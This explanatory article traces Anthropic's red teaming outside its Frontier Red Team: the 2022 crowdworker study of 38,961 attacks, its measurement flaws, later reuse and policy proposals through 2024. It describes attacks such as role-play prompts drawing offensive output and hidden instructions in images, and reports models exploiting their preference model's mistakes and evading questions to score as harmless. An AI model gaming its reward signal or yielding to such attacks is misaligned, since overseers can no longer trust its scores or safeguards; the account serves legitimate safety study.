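# Anthropic's red teaming outside the Frontier Red Team: who led it, the 2022 study and the policy proposals

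## What red teaming is, and who took it up at Anthropic in 2021 and 2022

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose, by hand or automatically, to find harmful behaviour before other people do. AI researchers borrowed the term from computer security, where a red team acts as a realistic attacker. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the well-known Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Outside that group, Anthropic began a red teaming project in November 2021, paying crowdworkers, people who take small jobs through online platforms, to try to provoke its models into bad behaviour. Two employees, Deep Ganguli and Liane Lovitt, led the project. In August 2022 they and 34 colleagues published the results in a paper, along with 38,961 recorded attacks. Anthropic's later proposals for red-teaming standards grew out of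 that paper.

### Two definitions

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines red teaming as both probing a language model for harmful outputs, using manual or automated methods, and then updating the model to avoid them.

*What is Red Teaming?*, published in October 2023 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives a wider definition. It defines red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". An output is a single reply, such as a racist joke, while a capability is something the model can do reliably. In its contribution to the document, Anthropic explains that this difference matters in national security because a would-be attacker needs precise and dependable help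 across many subtasks, so one alarming answer is of little use. Crowdworkers can spot a racist joke, but to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023. Infrastructural threats involve the data, servers and applications around the model. The one-sentence definition leaves out fixing what the testers find, although the Forum does describe applying safeguards and then testing again.

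The Forum admitted that "AI red teaming" had no settled meaning, and its own definition is loose. It covers more than 50 Microsoft employees probing Bing Chat in weekly sprints, 41 outside specialists testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, an automated program at DeepMind, and Anthropic's biosecurity sessions. Because the definition fits such different exercises, an outsider cannot use it to judge whether a company has tested its model properly.

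### Language models, preference models and two ways to use them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Researchers usually give its size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The largest model in the 2022 study had 52 billion. By itself, such a model continues whatever text it gets, so Anthropic put sample conversations before the user's words to make it behave like an assistant. The choice of words is also partly random, so the same question can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time.

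*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes the method Anthropic used to push the assistant towards better answers. At each turn of a conversation, a crowdworker saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful one, or the more harmful one if the worker was on the red-teaming task. The researchers left the meaning of "harmful" to the workers' judgement. A second model, the preference model, learned from these choices to score any reply. In the red-teaming work this is the harmlessness score, and a lower score means a more harmful reply.

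There are two obvious ways to use the preference model's scores. Rejection sampling filters the assistant's replies without changing the assistant. In the 2022 study, the system wrote 16 replies, scored them all and showed the worker the two least harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the assistant further by rewarding it for replies the preference model scores highly. RLHF takes a lot of computing during training and very little afterwards. Rejection sampling takes more computing later because the system has to write the extra replies every time someone asks a question.

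A model can also be perfectly harmless by refusing to do anything. Bai and colleagues measured this conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training preference models on both kinds of choices together largely fixed the problem for them. Assistants trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to red team than those trained for both.

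So the attacks were used to train the safer models as well as to test them, which helps explain why Anthropic's definition of red teaming includes repairing the model. Because red-team workers kept choosing the worse reply, their conversations tended to deteriorate. This was good for exploring bad behaviour, but Bai and colleagues suspected that it was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior", and noted that they had rarely collected examples of an assistant handling a hostile request well, as a hostage negotiator might.

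### Earlier red teaming at Facebook and DeepMind

Researchers at Facebook AI Research paid people to provoke a chatbot before Anthropic did. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes the work, which produced a dataset called Bot Adversarial Dialogues. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with a bot, chatting naturally while trying to trick it into saying something unsafe. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and guessed what share of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels. The team collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive.

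Humans wrote most of the offensive messages, having found that the easiest way to get a bot to be offensive was to be offensive first. The bots wrote the other third. If they wrote about half of all the messages, roughly one in four of their replies was offensive, which is a high rate even when people are trying to provoke them. Xu and colleagues used the conversations to build a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and offensive, and put it between the bot and the user.

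*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) still includes the dataset among the development data for entrants to a competition on evaluating dialogue systems. But the bots in it had only 345 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the largest was the same size as the smallest model in Anthropic's study.

DeepMind's researchers thought paid humans were the bottleneck. In February 2022 Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced them with a second language model. One model writes questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the offensive answers. The target was a chatbot version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the attacking model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it carry on. It wrote half a million questions,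 and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, which comes to 18,444 failures without any human having to think one up. (The Frontier Model Forum later summarised the project as having produced about 500,000 questions that elicited offensive replies. The researchers' own figure is tens of thousands.)

Perez and colleagues could push the success rate above 40% by training the attacker with reinforcement learning, but it then mostly repeated one trick. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. This is a general problem with automated attackers, because one that scores well may have exploited a single weakness thousands of times. People and machines also attacked differently. Of the human questions in Facebook's dataset, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method, so each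 approach was finding failures that the other would probably miss. The automated method still depended on human labour, because the classifier that judged the answers had been trained on data from Facebook's crowdworkers.

To show why red teaming was needed, Perez and colleagues pointed to Tay, a Twitter bot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 within 16 hours of releasing it, after hostile users got it to post racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this kind.

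Anthropic's team kept using human attackers but had them attack bigger models, including some trained with RLHF. As far as the team knew, no public dataset of attacks had covered RLHF models. Ethan Perez, the first author of DeepMind's paper, was also a core contributor to Anthropic's paper six months later.

### Ganguli, Clark and a team of one

*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile for The Verge, begins Ganguli's story in May 2020. He was research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and OpenAI had just published its paper on GPT-3, a language model that could do things he had not thought possible. He saw no sign in the data that progress was about to slow down, and he felt he had to get involved. His friend Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director and, according to Anthropic, one of its co-founders, wanted to hire him at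 Anthropic. The broad mission was to ensure that AI "interacts positively with people".

Field gives no starting date, but in late 2025 Ganguli spoke of his "whole four years" at Anthropic, which would put his arrival around the end of 2021. The first crowdworker attacks date from November of that year, so red teaming was probably among the first things he worked on.

The Societal Impacts team started as what Field calls a one-man operation, when Anthropic was only a research lab. Esin Durmus was the first person to join Ganguli, in February 2023, six months after the red-teaming paper. Anthropic now says on its *Societal Impacts* page that the team studies how AI affects people "both individually and collectively", which covers much more than red teaming.

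This account does not fully match the documents from 2022. The datasheet for the attacks, a standard form describing how a dataset was made, credits the "Societal Impacts and Alignment research groups", which suggests that Societal Impacts had more than one member. In the list of contributions to the April 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, Clark "led societal impacts efforts", while Ganguli led the collection of red-teaming data. Most likely, Societal Impacts was then Ganguli's job, under Clark's direction, with help from whoever else at the company had time.

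Clark, Ganguli and Lovitt had already argued for red teaming in print. In February 2022, the policy paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues) pointed out that developers can forecast how much a bigger model will improve overall but not which abilities it will gain. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Harmful abilities can appear just as abruptly, and nobody will know until a user happens to enter the right prompt.

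Ganguli and colleagues proposed red teaming, or searching for harmful inputs before release, as one of several remedies. They urged developers to do it internally and to publish their techniques, datasets and policy choices. Anthropic had a stake in this advice, as its own crowdworkers had been red teaming for about three months.

### Who did what on the 2022 paper

Researchers cite the red-teaming paper as "Ganguli et al.", but according to the contribution statement in its appendix, Ganguli and Lovitt co-led the project, analysed the data together and drafted the paper. In April she had been credited only with having "helped with red-teaming", mainly by designing the interface. By August she was joint lead, and nothing in the statement suggests that her role was junior to his.

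Lovitt did much of the work that made the study unusual. She interviewed people who had dealt with harmful content at large technology companies, reviewed the research on how such work affects the people who do it, and surveyed the crowdworkers about how they felt. Much of the resulting advice went into the design of the tasks, which gave workers clear warnings and let them avoid upsetting topics. She also wrote the datasheet.

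Jackson Kernion and Ben Mann built the system for collecting human feedback, and worked with Ganguli and Amanda Askell to build the web interfaces. Kernion and Josh Jacobson dealt with problems that the crowdworkers raised. Saurav Kadavath and Yuntao Bai trained the RLHF models, and Bai also trained the preference models and set up the rejection sampling. Nicholas Schiefer drew the map that groups similar attacks. Nova DasSarma wrote the filter that searched the data for personal information before release. Perez and Sam Bowman helped frame and present the paper's findings.

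The statement has a separate heading for policy work. Lovitt, Clark and Ganguli designed the proposals for how AI developers should share red-teaming methods and findings, and set out the arguments for and against releasing the attacks. All three also helped design and run the experiments, and Clark, the former policy director, took part in the pilot runs.

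## The 2022 study: 38,961 attacks on twelve models

### One attack, step by step

An attack in the 2022 study was a typed conversation between a crowdworker and an AI assistant. Ganguli and colleagues told workers to "make the AI behave badly", gave them a few example topics and otherwise left them to be creative. They asked workers to keep to one topic per conversation and avoid obvious profanity. Each worker wrote a short description of their plan before starting.

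After every message from the worker, the assistant produced two replies, and the worker continued the conversation with the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, and each choice gave Anthropic a labelled pair for the preference model. The researchers asked for four turns, though some workers stopped earlier or went on longer. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Five conversations made up one task.

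Each worker got a model at random, without knowing which. The plain model, the control, had one sample conversation placed before the worker's text. The prompted model had 14, all showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rejection sampling model was the prompted model with a filter, and the RLHF model had further training. Each type came in three sizes. The table gives the number of attacks on each model.

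| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

Nearly half of the attacks targeted the largest prompted model. The researchers chose this deliberately because the preference model learned from workers' choices between that model's replies, and Anthropic needed a preference model to build the rejection sampling and RLHF models. They also matched each assistant with a preference model of the same size, starting at 2.7 billion parameters, which complicates the main result.

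### Scoring a conversation

The preference model scored each of the assistant's replies given the conversation up to that point. Ganguli and colleagues used the lowest score in each conversation, the minimum harmlessness score, to measure how harmful the assistant's worst reply was.

In an invented example, a worker tries to get help spreading a nasty rumour about a colleague. The assistant refuses, then wavers, then suggests some wording, then backs off. Its four replies score 1.5, 0.3, −2.0 and 1.0. The minimum harmlessness score is −2.0, while the mean is 0.2, which would make the conversation look fairly innocent. The choice between minimum and mean made little difference to the study's results.

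Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If two possible replies score *a* and *b*, the preference model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b*−*a*)), a formula Bai and colleagues gave in April 2022. The predicted chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply is 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two.

### The red team and its protections

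Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task and could finish at least two tasks an hour, which put them at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on the crowdworkers.

About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects what those 50 could think of. Only 115 workers filled in a demographic survey. About two-thirds of them had a degree, twice the national share, and none was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether attacks differed between demographic groups.

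Anthropic gave all the attackers warnings, let them avoid topics, and advised them to take breaks. It added stronger protections only for a later review task, in which Upwork workers read and rated other people's attacks. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a Slack channel with the researchers. Anthropic paid them by the hour because specialists in harmful content had warned that quotas add to the stress. Most of the attackers worked through Mechanical Turk and were paid per task.

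The well-being survey also covered only the review task and drew 49 responses from 15 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, their ratings averaged 1.73 for attentive, 0.31 for upset and 0.24 for afraid, and some added that the work was fun. These results are encouraging but weak evidence for Ganguli and colleagues' claim that red team members enjoyed the work. Anyone who hated it and left would probably be missing from the averages, and the paper has no comparable figures for the people who wrote most of the attacks.

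### What the two measures showed

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Their ratings clustered at the two ends of the 0-to-4 scale, with more at 0. Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, and there was no clear trend with model size for any type.

The harmlessness score showed the same pattern for prompting and rejection sampling, but a different one for RLHF. By this measure, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and they matched rejection sampling at 52 billion parameters. Scores for the other three types stayed flat as model size increased. Both RLHF and rejection sampling still left a tail of very low scores, so neither made the assistant safe against a determined worker.

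The failure of prompting surprised the researchers because the same 14 sample conversations had made models noticeably less toxic in earlier work with a fixed set of test prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts are less adversarial than a person who keeps trying, which is a good argument for red teaming. Rejection sampling's success is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers read the conversations and thought those models often avoided harm by being evasive.

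Reviewers also tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by type of harm. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent misconduct such as lying or cheating. Attacks seeking help with lying or cheating worked relatively often, perhaps because they are subtler. In a short memo summarising the study, Anthropic adds that workers judged attacks involving misinformation more successful than those involving digital piracy. Another 916 attacks sought personal information. The model had made up some of the addresses it gave, but the researchers could not verify whether details such as identity numbers were real, so they removed every match their filter caught.

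### Is the RLHF trend real?

In the abstract, Ganguli and colleagues write that RLHF models are "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale". They do not mention there that only one of their two measures shows this. Worse, it is the measure that Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to maximise. Footnote 11 admits as much, explaining that the models' scores are what one would expect "by design". (It also gets the direction wrong, predicting "low harmlessness scores" when low means harmful.)

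An April experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that the overlap matters. They split their human choices in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained assistants against one preference model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the score from the model used in training rose above the other, which means the assistants were learning to exploit that model's mistakes. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. Since every larger RLHF assistant in the red-teaming study also had a larger preference model, some of the trend may come from better training signals rather than the assistant's size.

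The general problem is that a judge can make different mistakes on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for judges that give a yes-or-no verdict. Let *α* be the true success rate of the attacks, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The success rate measured by the judge then averages *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on the first system and undercounts them on the second. A preference model could easily have this kind of bias when it judges an RLHF model that has learned to score well on it.

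The score has some value. When Bai and colleagues tried it on Facebook's Bot Adversarial Dialogues, replies that people had marked as harmful scored significantly lower. But none of Facebook's bots had been trained against Anthropic's preference model.

The workers' ratings can't settle the matter either. They were rating their own performance, and someone who has struggled to get a harmful reply may count a mildly rude one as a success. The study needed outsiders to rate attacks on RLHF models of every size, but its review task covered only the 52-billion-parameter prompted and RLHF models. The trend with size is therefore plausible but unproven. The case for rejection sampling is stronger because, although that method also selects replies by the preference model's score, the workers' own ratings support it.

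Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences between the attackers could explain their results. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each worker a separate baseline, so that a model does not look weak merely because skilled people attacked it. They also controlled for the platform and for how harmful the worker's written plan was, and the main results held. However, this check does not correct for a flawed score. It used the same preference model to rate the plans, although that model had only learned to score replies from an assistant. The regression also has no term for practice. Anthropic could build the safer models only after collecting attacks on the prompted one, so the people who attacked them may have had months of experience.

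### People disagreed about success

In the review task, three reviewers rated each of the 1,000 sampled attacks on the same scale as the original worker. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement among the four raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.32. For example, if two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.32 would mean they agreed 66% of the time.

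Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers turned ratings into a yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original attacker. That is still only moderate. The preference model's training data had a similar problem, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of choices between replies, in a task where a coin flip gets 50%. (Those choices covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness.)

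More recent raters have sometimes agreed more. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated replies from four models, with an overall agreement of 0.799 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to Fleiss's kappa. Alpha can count near misses as partial agreement, which Fleiss's kappa does not, so the improvement over 0.32 may be smaller than it looks. Agreement was lowest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.534, possibly because people disagree more about borderline cases, which matter more when a model has few blatant failures.

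Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the model did what it was asked from whether the result could hurt anyone. When they requested fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two automated classifiers flagged the story for violence, while another treated it as parody. Anthropic's workers had to judge such cases without a definition of harm, so their modest agreement is not surprising.

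### Attacks that are missing

Some workers saved time with templates, repeatedly asking for insults and changing only the target group and the insult's first letter. This is a sensible way to earn money on a platform that pays per task, but it adds many near-duplicates to the dataset.

Other workers asked for dangerous technical instructions. The researchers did not know whether these workers had the expertise to tell a working answer from nonsense, so a rating of 4 may only mean that the reply sounded convincing. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge.

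None of the 38,961 attacks in the released dataset tried to get malicious code, even though the models had trained partly on Python. The dataset also lacks a class of successful attacks that a few Anthropic employees found through informal testing, which exposed a serious weakness. When they asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, it produced offensive material.

### How researchers reused the data

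The twelve models are obsolete, and their failure rates don't show how the Claude models of December 2026 would perform. The attacks stayed useful for longer. Four months after the paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used them in *Constitutional AI* to train an assistant without any human labels for harm. They showed a model a hostile message, let it reply, and then told it to criticise and rewrite its reply according to a written principle. Another round of training used an AI's choices between replies instead of crowdworkers' choices.

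For the hostile messages, they took 42,496 human-written prompts from Anthropic's red teaming and had a model write 140,335 more. A prompt here is a conversation up to any one of the worker's messages, so one attack can supply several. The method still depended on human attackers, though it did not use human judgements of harm.

The same researchers concluded that the older data had probably taught the preference model to reward evasive replies. For the new tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a reply that explained the assistant's objection over an equally harmless one that avoided the question. The measured gap in harmlessness between assistants trained only to be helpful and assistants trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in April. The researchers attributed this to the new instruction, although they had also changed the supplier of workers.

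The researchers also trained a model to predict the 0-to-4 ratings from the full conversation. On 64 hand-picked prompts, it predicted that the largest RLHF assistant trained for harmlessness became less harmful during training, while the helpful-only version became more harmful. This is some evidence for RLHF that does not come from the preference model's score. However, the result covers only one model size, and the researchers warn that workers may have used the rating scale differently from one another.

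Outside researchers also used the data. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming project, lists it among its datasets. STAR's participants spent about as much time annotating (1,622 hours) as attacking (1,614 hours), whereas reviewers in the 2022 study looked at about 3% of the attacks.

### Can success rates be compared at all?

DeepMind's 3.7% is a share of single questions, while Anthropic's 35% is a share of conversations in which a worker might see eight replies, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's models were ten times worse. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of being harmful, about 34% of eight-reply conversations would include at least one harmful reply.

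Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in published research on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training. One team had reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it gave its own method 392 tries at each request and the rival only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When the researchers repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each to a version of Meta's Llama 2, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, not far below the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak.

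Different judges can rank two models differently even when they score the same outputs. Wan and colleagues ran one automated attack on two Llama models and gave all 1,040 replies to eight evaluators. The first author's labels put the success rates nearly equal, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. One evaluator gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 2 look weaker, and another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 3 look weaker. Of these two gaps, only the second was statistically significant after correction. A second attack was far more effective than the first according to all eight evaluators, so large differences can hold across judges even if small ones don't.

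In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took Anthropic's 2022 instructions and four other sets, rewrote them for different harms and levels of detail, and gave them to an AI attacker. Across more than 20,000 attacks on five models, the success rate was 18.0% with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. It was 21.7% for instructions with worked examples and 14.4% for those without, and instructions that defined harm did worse than those that didn't. Because each original text had its own length, examples and definitions, the separate effects of these features are uncertain, and human attackers might respond differently. Still, Anthropic's instructions were unusually open-ended, and different wording could well have changed the 35%.

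The 2022 study also doesn't report how often each model misbehaved when nobody was attacking it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pairs every success rate with the rate of unsafe replies to the same requests without a jailbreak, since a model may reply unsafely anyway. It also warns that a single success rate can shift by chance between runs.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that none of this affects red teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible. One transcript is enough for that, and Ganguli and colleagues printed examples in which even the rejection sampling and RLHF models gave harmful answers before they began to refuse.

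## From a research paper to a policy position, 2022 to June 2024

### Five open questions

Ganguli and colleagues ended the 2022 paper with a policy argument that incentives should change so that more organisations would share their red teaming findings when it was safe to do so. Most organisations that red team their systems have strong reasons to keep quiet, they wrote, because the data are offensive and may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details about the product. But if companies never discuss their findings, nobody else can learn from them, and this matters more as systems become more capable and the findings more worrying.

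Ganguli and colleagues had worked in isolation and would have liked other people's help with five questions: who should red team and why, how to protect those people, what to tell them about the task and the models, how to annotate and analyse the data, and what counts as a successful attack, on which their own raters often disagreed. They suggested that people from several disciplines meet, compare methods and work towards a consensus. They did not say who should organise this, or why a company with good reasons for secrecy would take part.

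### Whether to publish the attacks

The field also had no agreed way to release red-team findings, so the researchers set out their own arguments in an appendix. They argued for release mainly because others could use the attacks to build safety classifiers, study automated red teaming and learn about failures sooner. Few others could afford to collect such data, since the crowdworkers were paid $60,000 and engineering and computing brought the total cost to at least ten times that. The researchers also thought release suited Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit.

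The main argument against releasing the data was that somebody could use it to train a harmful model. In June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a model called GPT-4chan on posts from a message board notorious for racism and sexism, and later put it online. This example only partly supports the argument, because that researcher did not need Anthropic's data. The attacks might also upset readers, contain personal details that the filter had missed, or point criminals to weaknesses in products already in use. Finally, critics might use the nastiest examples to give Anthropic bad press. The researchers deserve credit for listing this last worry, since it is the kind of motive that keeps other companies quiet.

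They decided that the benefits of release outweighed the risks, but regretted deciding "in a vacuum" rather than in a neutral forum. That phrase slightly overstates their isolation, since they had consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies with language models in use, who generally favoured release. They had not heard from the public and thought they had probably missed useful views from other disciplines.

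Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, part of an undated response to the UK government, reports "hundreds of thousands of free downloads" of one red-teaming dataset. It does not name the dataset, but the 2022 attacks are the most likely candidate. Stanford researchers also turned some of the attacks into a standard test for other companies' models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* lists 995 items and marks the test as saturated, which generally means that models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

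### A "shovel ready" idea

In September 2022 Anthropic condensed the paper into a short memo, with its policy team's email address at the bottom. Ganguli and colleagues had mostly asked for discussion in the paper, but in the memo they advised directly that developers "should regularly employ red teaming" to find unexpected effects, estimate their size and likelihood, and decide where to spend resources before the public encounters them. They repeated that researchers had no shared norms, best practices or technical standards for red teaming.

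The memo also simplified the evidence in a way that made RLHF look better than the study supported. Its chart of safety techniques shows only the harmlessness score, which improved as RLHF models got larger, and omits the workers' own ratings, which did not improve with size.

At the end of that month Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a Senate committee that testing infrastructure would help the United States take advantage of AI's industrialisation. He was more specific about red teaming in early 2023, after a reader on the forum LessWrong asked why an Anthropic post about safety had hardly mentioned the policy team. In a reply posted by a colleague called Zac, Clark, who by then led the policy team, credited Societal Impacts with leading the red teaming work and said that Policy had helped with the paper and some of the research. He thought red teaming was a great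 idea to push to policymakers because it was "shovel ready", a phrase for building projects that can start at once. He said it had "some decent chance of helping out" with the larger models of the future.

Clark also explained why Anthropic spent so much time on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. He expected companies and universities to do most of the research on safety tests, but thought NIST was one of the best bodies to standardise some of the results and spread them through government. He also did some red teaming himself when he showed Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, getting it to engage with a question about making rabies airborne to show how weak its safeguards were.

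In June 2023, responding to a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency, Anthropic (2023) urged the government to "mandate external red teaming". It also wanted outside auditors who understood machine learning, could protect trade secrets and would not undermine American competitiveness. When it announced these proposals in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, however, the company acknowledged that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating even the AI systems of the day.

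### National security becomes a separate project

In 2022 Anthropic was unsure whether its crowdworkers could tell a working weapon recipe from convincing nonsense. In July 2023, its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* described a different way to test for such dangers. Experts with decades of experience first define the threat: which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's help would have to be. They then spend 100 hours or more probing the model alongside language-model specialists. Finally, the team turns what the experts know into automated tests that it can repeat on later models.

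Anthropic tried this on biology over six months, giving the experts a secure version of its model without the monitoring on its public products. The model could sometimes produce expert-level information, though this was rare in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic thought the added risk was probably small at the time but could become serious within two or three years. It also found that output filters and changes to training reduced the danger.

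Anthropic had published its crowdworkers' attacks, but it judged the details of its biological weapons work too sensitive to publish and briefed governments and other AI companies instead. That is reasonable for biological weapons, but everyone else has to take the findings on trust. In response, Anthropic argued that new, impartial third parties should run national-security tests.

The company was already hiring for a dedicated research team that became the Frontier Red Team. In *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, another part of its response to the UK government, Anthropic said that an unnamed former UK government official on its technical staff was launching the team. It listed six teams working on safety and social questions, including Societal Impacts and Trust & Safety, and placed this person outside all six. National-security testing therefore had separate leadership from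 the group that had run the crowdworker study.

### "More art than science"

Ganguli and Clark returned to the subject in October 2023 with Nicholas Schiefer and Marina Favaro, but without Lovitt. Their *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, published by Anthropic, described what had gone wrong when the company tried to test its own models.

Anthropic still relied mainly on crowdworkers for human evaluation. This was slow and expensive, and the results depended on how creative, motivated and observant the workers were. Unhelpful replies could also pass for harmless ones. Anthropic had misread its results in a similar way on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias on which 0 means no bias. Some of its models scored 0 because they weren't answering the questions, but the researchers were pleased with the scores until a colleague who had helped create the test asked whether the models were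 answering at all.

Red teaming with experts raised different problems. Ganguli and his co-authors called it "presently more art than science", because experts had no standard process that would allow fair comparisons between models. Some national-security work required people with security clearances, who might be unable to tell Anthropic what they found. Testing could also put the company at legal risk if a model produced legally controlled information.

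Outside audits were also harder than Anthropic had expected. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested Anthropic's models for abilities such as copying themselves and gathering resources, and Anthropic had to provide full-time technical help. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff thought they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the auditors' methods. They may well have been right, but an audit is less independent when the company being audited helps design it.

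The four authors wanted governments to pay for better evaluation research, give NIST more money and encourage a public "AI safety leaderboard". They also asked for a safe harbour, or legal protection, for companies that work with governments and third parties to test for national-security risks.

### The post of 12 June 2024

Anthropic brought this work together in a post called "Challenges in red teaming AI systems", which appears to be unsigned. Plushcap's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), an index entry for the post, has a dash in place of an author. That is weak evidence by itself, but the press coverage also credits only the company. So there is no good basis for attributing the post to Ganguli, Lovitt or Clark, however much it draws on their earlier work.

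According to *Anthropic Explores Challenges and Methods in AI Red Teaming* (Moen, 2024), the post's central complaint was that developers may use different techniques to assess the same threat, so nobody can objectively compare the safety of their systems. For example, if one company has chemists question a model for a month and another runs an automated attack overnight, both can truthfully report that they red teamed their models for chemical weapons.

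By then it mattered what counted as red teaming. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered NIST to write standards for it and had required developers of high-risk models to share their results with the government. Lazzaro noted in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) that the standards had still not been published. The law firm Fenwick wrote in its note on the post, *Developments Toward Standardizing AI 'Red Teaming'* (2024), that some AI vendors may also make red teaming a condition of certain promises to cover legal claims.

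### Four kinds of red teaming

Anthropic sorted its methods into four groups, and the first was testing by experts in a particular field. This group included the national-security work and Policy Vulnerability Testing, in which outside specialists probe topics covered by Anthropic's usage policy. It also included a project with the AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Most red teaming happens in English and from an American point of view, so the partners tested in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay on subjects relevant to Singapore. Marketing-Interactive reported that the agency planned to use Anthropic's models and research tools to design red-teaming methods for the country's languages and cultures.

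Experts can find subtle problems that others would miss. But Lazzaro reports that Anthropic also saw serious drawbacks: the work is hard to scale and narrow in scope, and it often turns up isolated failures that are hard to fix and reveal little about safety in ordinary use.

Models that attack other models have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They are fast and can cover many risks. One model acts as the red team and writes attacks, and the developers then train a model on the results to resist similar attacks, which Anthropic calls the blue team's job. They can repeat the cycle to look for new attacks. DeepMind's attacker, which kept asking about being invisible, shows how this could go wrong, since a model may become very good at resisting one trick. The October 2023 paper had also warned that tests written by a model may inherit its biases and invented facts.

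The third group covers new kinds of input and output. The Claude 3 models could read images, and an attacker can hide instructions in a picture. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had tested the models before release for risks including fraud, extremism and threats to child safety. This group is defined by its target rather than its method, because either experts or models could carry out the attacks.

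The last group, open-ended testing by crowdworkers and the public, was the closest to the 2022 study. Anthropic's example of public testing was the AI Village at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where visitors in 2023 attacked models from eight developers, including Anthropic. In Lazzaro's account, this group had the longest list of benefits relative to its challenges, but many of those benefits went to the participants, who learned something and had a say in AI safety. The testing offered breadth but little depth in finding problems. Two years after the 2022 study, Anthropic was presenting its original method largely as a way to involve the public.

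### From expert findings to automated tests

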